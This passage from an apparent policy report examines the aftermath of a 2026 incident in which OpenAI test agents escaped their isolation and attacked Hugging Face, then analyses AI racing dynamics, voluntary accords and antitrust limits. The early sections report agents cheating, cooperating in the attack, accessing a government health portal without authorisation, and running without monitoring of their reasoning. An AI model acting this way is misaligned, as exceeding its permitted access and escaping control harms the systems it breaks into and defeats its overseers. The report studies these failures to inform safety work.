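This pattern may have had an innocent origin. Before agents could escape from a test environment, monitoring them there probably seemed less urgent than monitoring agents that worked on the company's own code. In its published accounts, OpenAI doesn't say who decided which work to monitor, whether anyone proposed monitoring these tests, or whether cost or delay played a part. Without that information, outsiders can't determine what caused the gap in monitoring.

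### Who decided what the investigators could ask

Three outside researchers investigated the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI originally planned for two days, but invited them back and supplied fuller data after they pointed out gaps. METR received around 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and spoke in some depth to nine researchers. It took no payment, though it used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

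OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The warning sign in May fell outside that period. The responses on 27 June and 5 July fell within it, but METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards had worked, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. As a result, the independent report doesn't explain why staff failed to prevent the attack after seeing three warning signs. The public has only OpenAI's explanation, and the company says it is still reviewing its processes.

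The investigation's scope also excluded several matters from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations, including how the behaviour had developed in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. In September, Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The prime minister complained that the company had taken far too long to tell the government.

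The investigators also couldn't question the internal model that ran most of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it for safety reasons. There was too much material for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they expect that some of its errors remain. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but METR says nothing it removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings.

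Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Politicians have met similar limits. In a letter dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI might have limited an independent audit. A follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar noted that OpenAI had answered an earlier request for information by referring to its conference talk, blog post and other published reports.

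OpenAI had some legitimate reasons for setting limits. It was still dealing with the incident, and a full copy of its data could have revealed trade secrets or methods of attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to address these concerns, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under strict confidentiality. The auditors could then reach their own view of how the company responded, even if they had to leave some details out of the public report.

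### The two analyses compared

The accident-centred and sociotechnical analyses use much of the same evidence but lead to different recommendations:

| | Accident-centred analysis | Sociotechnical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | Models that cheated and rarely gave up, isolation with hidden flaws, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Warnings that stayed with separate groups, unclear rules for stopping a test, stronger safeguards for products than for research, an outside investigation within limits the company set |
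| Recommends | Better training, stronger isolation, monitors on all powerful models that use tools | Clear authority to stop and restart tests, a shared record of warnings, investigators who choose their own questions |
| Cannot show | Why people let the tests continue, or whether the fixes will work against a new kind of failure | How much each organisational weakness mattered, or whether better communication would have prevented the attack |

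OpenAI's plan includes both technical and organizational measures, so the two approaches are compatible in practice. The technical fixes may be more reliable in some cases. A working network barrier will stop an agent even if nobody has read the latest warning. But people have to maintain the barrier, and OpenAI observes that several small changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. Somebody then has to notice the gap, tell the right person and have the authority to halt the work.

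The organisational recommendations have weaknesses too. A shared record of warnings can become so long that nobody reads it, and a team that stops tests too readily may lose its colleagues' support. OpenAI could check its new process through exercises in which a small team plants a realistic warning in an ordinary test and measures how long the responders take to stop the test. The results would provide evidence about safety culture without waiting for another attack.

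### Did competition cause the lapses?

Public evidence does not establish that competitive pressure caused the lapses at OpenAI. The company does not name it as a cause, and METR's seven questions did not cover deadlines, staffing or rivals. An organisation without competitors could also have failed to anticipate that its agents would cooperate, or left a warning with the wrong team.

The most suggestive evidence is the New York Times report that executives told two employees who were worried about monitoring that tests had to move as fast as possible. If this was the company's general attitude, it could explain both the missing monitors and the quick return to testing on 7 July. But the report doesn't show that the exchange affected these tests. Any haste may also have had causes other than rivalry.

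OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that drove most of the attack, so no launch date depended on it directly. Pressure to release could still have mattered, because GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests and lessons from a research model may help to build the next product.

There is clearer evidence that commercial secrecy limited what outsiders could learn afterwards. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. METR reports that OpenAI removed some figures and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, both to protect intellectual property. Companies guard such information largely because rivals could use it, so competition can make an incident harder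 to investigate even if it didn't contribute to the incident.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is a good place to look for a more direct link to competitive pressure. Messages and meeting notes from the two days before it might show whether anyone asked for a longer pause, who refused, and whether they mentioned a release date or a competitor. An investigator could compare these records with those for the long-task model that OpenAI did pause. If staff faced similar risks in both cases but had a deadline only when they resumed testing, there would be much stronger evidence that competitive pressure, or at least haste, influenced the decision.

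## Can one company's restraint, or a rule for all, slow the race?

If competition makes AI companies hurry, a company that wants to slow down can act alone, agree with its rivals that they will all slow down, or ask governments for a rule that binds every company. Each option has its own weaknesses, and events in 2026 gave some evidence of how they work in practice.

### Five conditions for cooperation

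*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes careful development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they cooperated by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Companies that cooperate in this way can still compete on everything else.

A company does best to cooperate if

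p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here p is its estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither does. Five conditions make cooperation more attractive:

| Condition | Effect | What it means for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | Each expects the other to be careful |
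| Shared upside | Raises a | Both gain a lot if both are careful |
| Low exposure | Raises b | A company that is careful alone loses little |
| Low advantage | Lowers c | Rushing past a careful rival gains little |
| Shared downside | Lowers d | Both lose a lot if both rush |

In the two-company game with second place worth 60, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be careful. Adding 1 to the payoff for being careful against a careful rival (a), or subtracting 1 from the payoff for being reckless against one (c), lowers that threshold to 32%. Making either change to the payoffs against a reckless rival (b and d) lowers it to 20%. In this example, protecting a careful company from a reckless rival therefore helps more than rewarding both for being careful.

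Trust between AI companies was fragile in 2026. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, partly because of its rivals, so those rivals had less reason to expect it to hold back. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust reinforces itself, because a company that sees a rival trust it less has reason to trust that rival less. The shared benefit of slowing down looked more promising, because many people inside the companies said publicly that they wanted a slower pace.

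OpenAI took a large but perhaps not ruinous risk when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic, but OpenAI had a new leading model on sale 50 days later. The advantage from rushing also seemed limited, since the lead changed hands within weeks. But companies act on the advantage they expect. President Trump said of the contest that "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A developer who believes this will see a large advantage in rushing and a large risk in being careful alone.

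AI companies may now have more to lose from each other's accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its rivals lost little. But *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that after that attack and other break-ins by AI agents, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. If one company's accident gets the others investigated too, each has more reason to care about the others' safeguards.

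### Why three companies race faster than they would together

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much competition might speed up AI development. In Gan's model, three companies go through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers.

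Some of the danger comes from having a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer. If researchers learned nothing about safety in that time, delay would increase the risk.

Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much an extra month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Delay also means the companies get their money later, a cost Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The three companies acting together would therefore accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

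A company acting alone demands a much larger reduction. A catastrophe at any company would ruin all three, but the company that speeds up counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. The contest for the prize adds to this. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. That gain comes entirely at the rivals' expense, so it is worth nothing to the three companies together, but it is worth 2.5% a month to the company that gets ahead. Since that company counts only a third of the harm, it accepts another month of delay only if the hazard falls by at least

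3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%,

or 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together. The results below use Gan's main assumptions:

| | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm from its own speed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
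| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that delays AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The common rule that is best for the three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The two causes of racing multiply each other, so removing either one slows the companies greatly.

These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies raced this fast under these conditions, but it can't show that a contest makes real companies race. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest would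 produce the assumed race, because the companies would want to go faster than that even without a contest.

The best common rule is also close to a halt. The period ends after 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By then the companies would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than their entire original supply. A rule that delays AI by at most a year leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, so much of the benefit depends on restraint that lasts for years.

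### One careful company, more safety work or open publication

If only one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. If that one company cuts its research to 10% instead, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make the same cut.

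If one company slows down, its rivals might even speed up. They are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But their chance of winning is also closer to even, where a head start raises it the most. If one of three equal companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the model gives little reason to expect rivals to follow a small act of restraint.

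Requiring more safety work helps, but the companies in the model undo some of the benefit by moving computing power from serving customers to capability research. If all three must spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they spend the other 75% on capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. If a common rule also limits their speed, the chance falls to 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates the shift away from customers, because its companies earn nothing from them during the period. A real company needs customers to pay for its chips, so compulsory safety work would probably take some computing power from capability research too.

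Companies would also offset part of the benefit of better safety methods by speeding up. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. But they would instead spend 61% of their computing power on capabilities, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

One of Gan's proposals is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider the whole danger from the industry's progress. The companies would then slow to the same pace as under the best rule applied to all of them.

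This result holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that publishes late gets a head start, and if companies keep some findings private, they have a reason to race again. Each would be tempted to hide its best idea, so somebody would have to enforce the arrangement. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and criminals. The model includes only danger from AI that escapes control, so it excludes the harm if publication helps someone build a weapon.

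### What rivals can't see

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down would fail because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because companies in their model can respond to each other as the race goes on. A company may keep its promise if it expects that breaking it would start a race.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and new models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats by working at full speed gains a lasting lead of three months' work at that speed.

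Transparency matters most when the danger is moderate. Firms race if the danger is low enough, even when they can see everything, and can sustain restraint if it is high enough, however long models stay hidden. In between, restraint can last only if rivals discover hidden models soon enough. With profit figures from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk whenever capabilities exceed the safety threshold, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 lets restraint survive a discovery delay about seven times as long.

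Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. OpenAI's November agreement with four outside organisations might help, but only if the evaluators can tell rivals or the public how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are. Even if that transparency makes restraint possible, a race between both firms remains a possible equilibrium, so each firm still needs a reason to expect the other to hold back.

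### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

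People in an assurance game, where each would slow down if the others did, would make requests like these. But someone who wanted to look responsible without giving anything up could make them too, because supporting a joint slowdown doesn't commit anyone to slowing down first. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to see whether these leaders accept inspections or limits that require them to give something up.

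OpenAI's decision on 28 September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a small test of what happens when one company holds back. Its rivals showed no obvious sign of slowing down in response. In the next eight weeks, Google released two Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic shortened the time between releases of its leading models. But OpenAI withheld one product because of its faults and did not promise to do less research. Its rivals may also have already planned their releases. Gan's model, too, predicts little response to such a small step.

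### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Amodei and Musk signed for Anthropic and xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The text, which IANS quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

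- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

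The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The measures are voluntary for now, though the text says that making them law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord also sets no limit on speed, although Amodei and Musk had both publicly supported a slower pace that month.

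In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't evidence of the accord's actual effect. The four layers could still make companies safer at their current speed. They address some weaknesses that OpenAI's July incident exposed, and a board committee might have asked why nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning during hacking tests. But companies don't have to publish the audit results, so the accord gives them little new reason to trust each other.

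Earlier attempts at self-regulation had mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. The AI accord has no such regulator, and the government's review of new models before release is also voluntary (Ferraro, 2026, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*).

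AI companies may still face some legal pressure. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts says the force will consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

### What companies may agree and what the law can require

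If the six companies used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace, they might break American antitrust law. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

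Felstead considers a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause, and other developers would pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

| Reason for the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Little, because the companies have no agreement |
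| The companies sign a contract with each other | Considerable, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause when told to | Uncertain, because a court might see a coordinated restriction or might weigh the benefits |
| A law requires it | None |

The legal risk is therefore greatest for a contract between the companies, though such a contract might be enough to stop the race if they are in an assurance game. A sympathetic administration couldn't remove that risk by declining to sue, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue.

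In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI, and to start assisting it. Felstead thinks that stopping alone would probably be lawful, but that assisting would presumably need the other company's consent and could turn the promise into an illegal agreement. Other forms of cooperation look less legally risky, such as the safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic each ran on the other's public models in 2025. But uncertainty about the law can discourage even lawful cooperation, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance.

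A binding law gives a company that does safety work less reason to fear that a rival is skipping it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them. Felstead notes that this raises minimum safety practices for all these developers in a coordinated way.

These duties don't limit how fast companies develop AI, so the Act is closer to Gan's compulsory safety share than to a common rule on speed. Compulsory testing time can slow everyone a little. If every developer had to give outside testers the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice, none would fall behind the others by waiting. But each could keep training its next model during the tests, so the rule would delay releases more than research.

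### The case against a common rule

A common rule might mainly protect the companies already ahead. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. The largest developers also have better access to the people who write the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that these developers discussed the regulation of frontier models at the White House in August, and that smaller companies were unhappy.

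Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on smaller companies. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% at one with $100 million. A government can exempt smaller developers, for example by applying the rule only to those that use more than a certain amount of computing power. It is harder to be fair to a company just behind the leader, since a rule that slows everyone equally would leave that company in second place.

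Protecting incumbents might make the race safer, though it could raise prices for customers. In Gan's model, two racing companies devote 11% of their computing power to capabilities and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four devote 95% and face an 81% chance. But in Polborn's model, two is often the most dangerous number of competitors, so having fewer may not always be safer.

Verification is a more serious problem for a strict rule. Companies use the same chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers, so an inspector can't tell how chips are being used just by counting them. Under Gan's best common rule, a company could secretly raise its capability research from 0.06% to 0.6% of its computing power by diverting only about half a percent of its chips. By the model's formula, its research would then go about three times as fast. Under the looser rule that allows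 7.7%, a company would have to divert another 7.7% of its chips to go 1.4 times as fast. The rule that would be safest if everyone followed it is therefore also the easiest to cheat on. Inspections close enough to catch such cheating might also reveal trade secrets, which gives companies a reason to resist them.

Finally, some developers may stay outside the rule. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer index signed the White House Accord, but Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not. An American law could apply to these four when they sell in the United States, but it would have less influence over what they train elsewhere. The fear of losing to China would also make such a law harder to pass.

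How much outsiders weaken a rule depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, every company's research adds its own danger, so a careless outsider increases the risk from the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced capabilities matter, so an outsider adds no danger until it catches up. Under that model, leaders who were six months ahead could pause for about six months before an outsider caught up. They could pause for longer if the outsiders had been advancing mainly by copying them.
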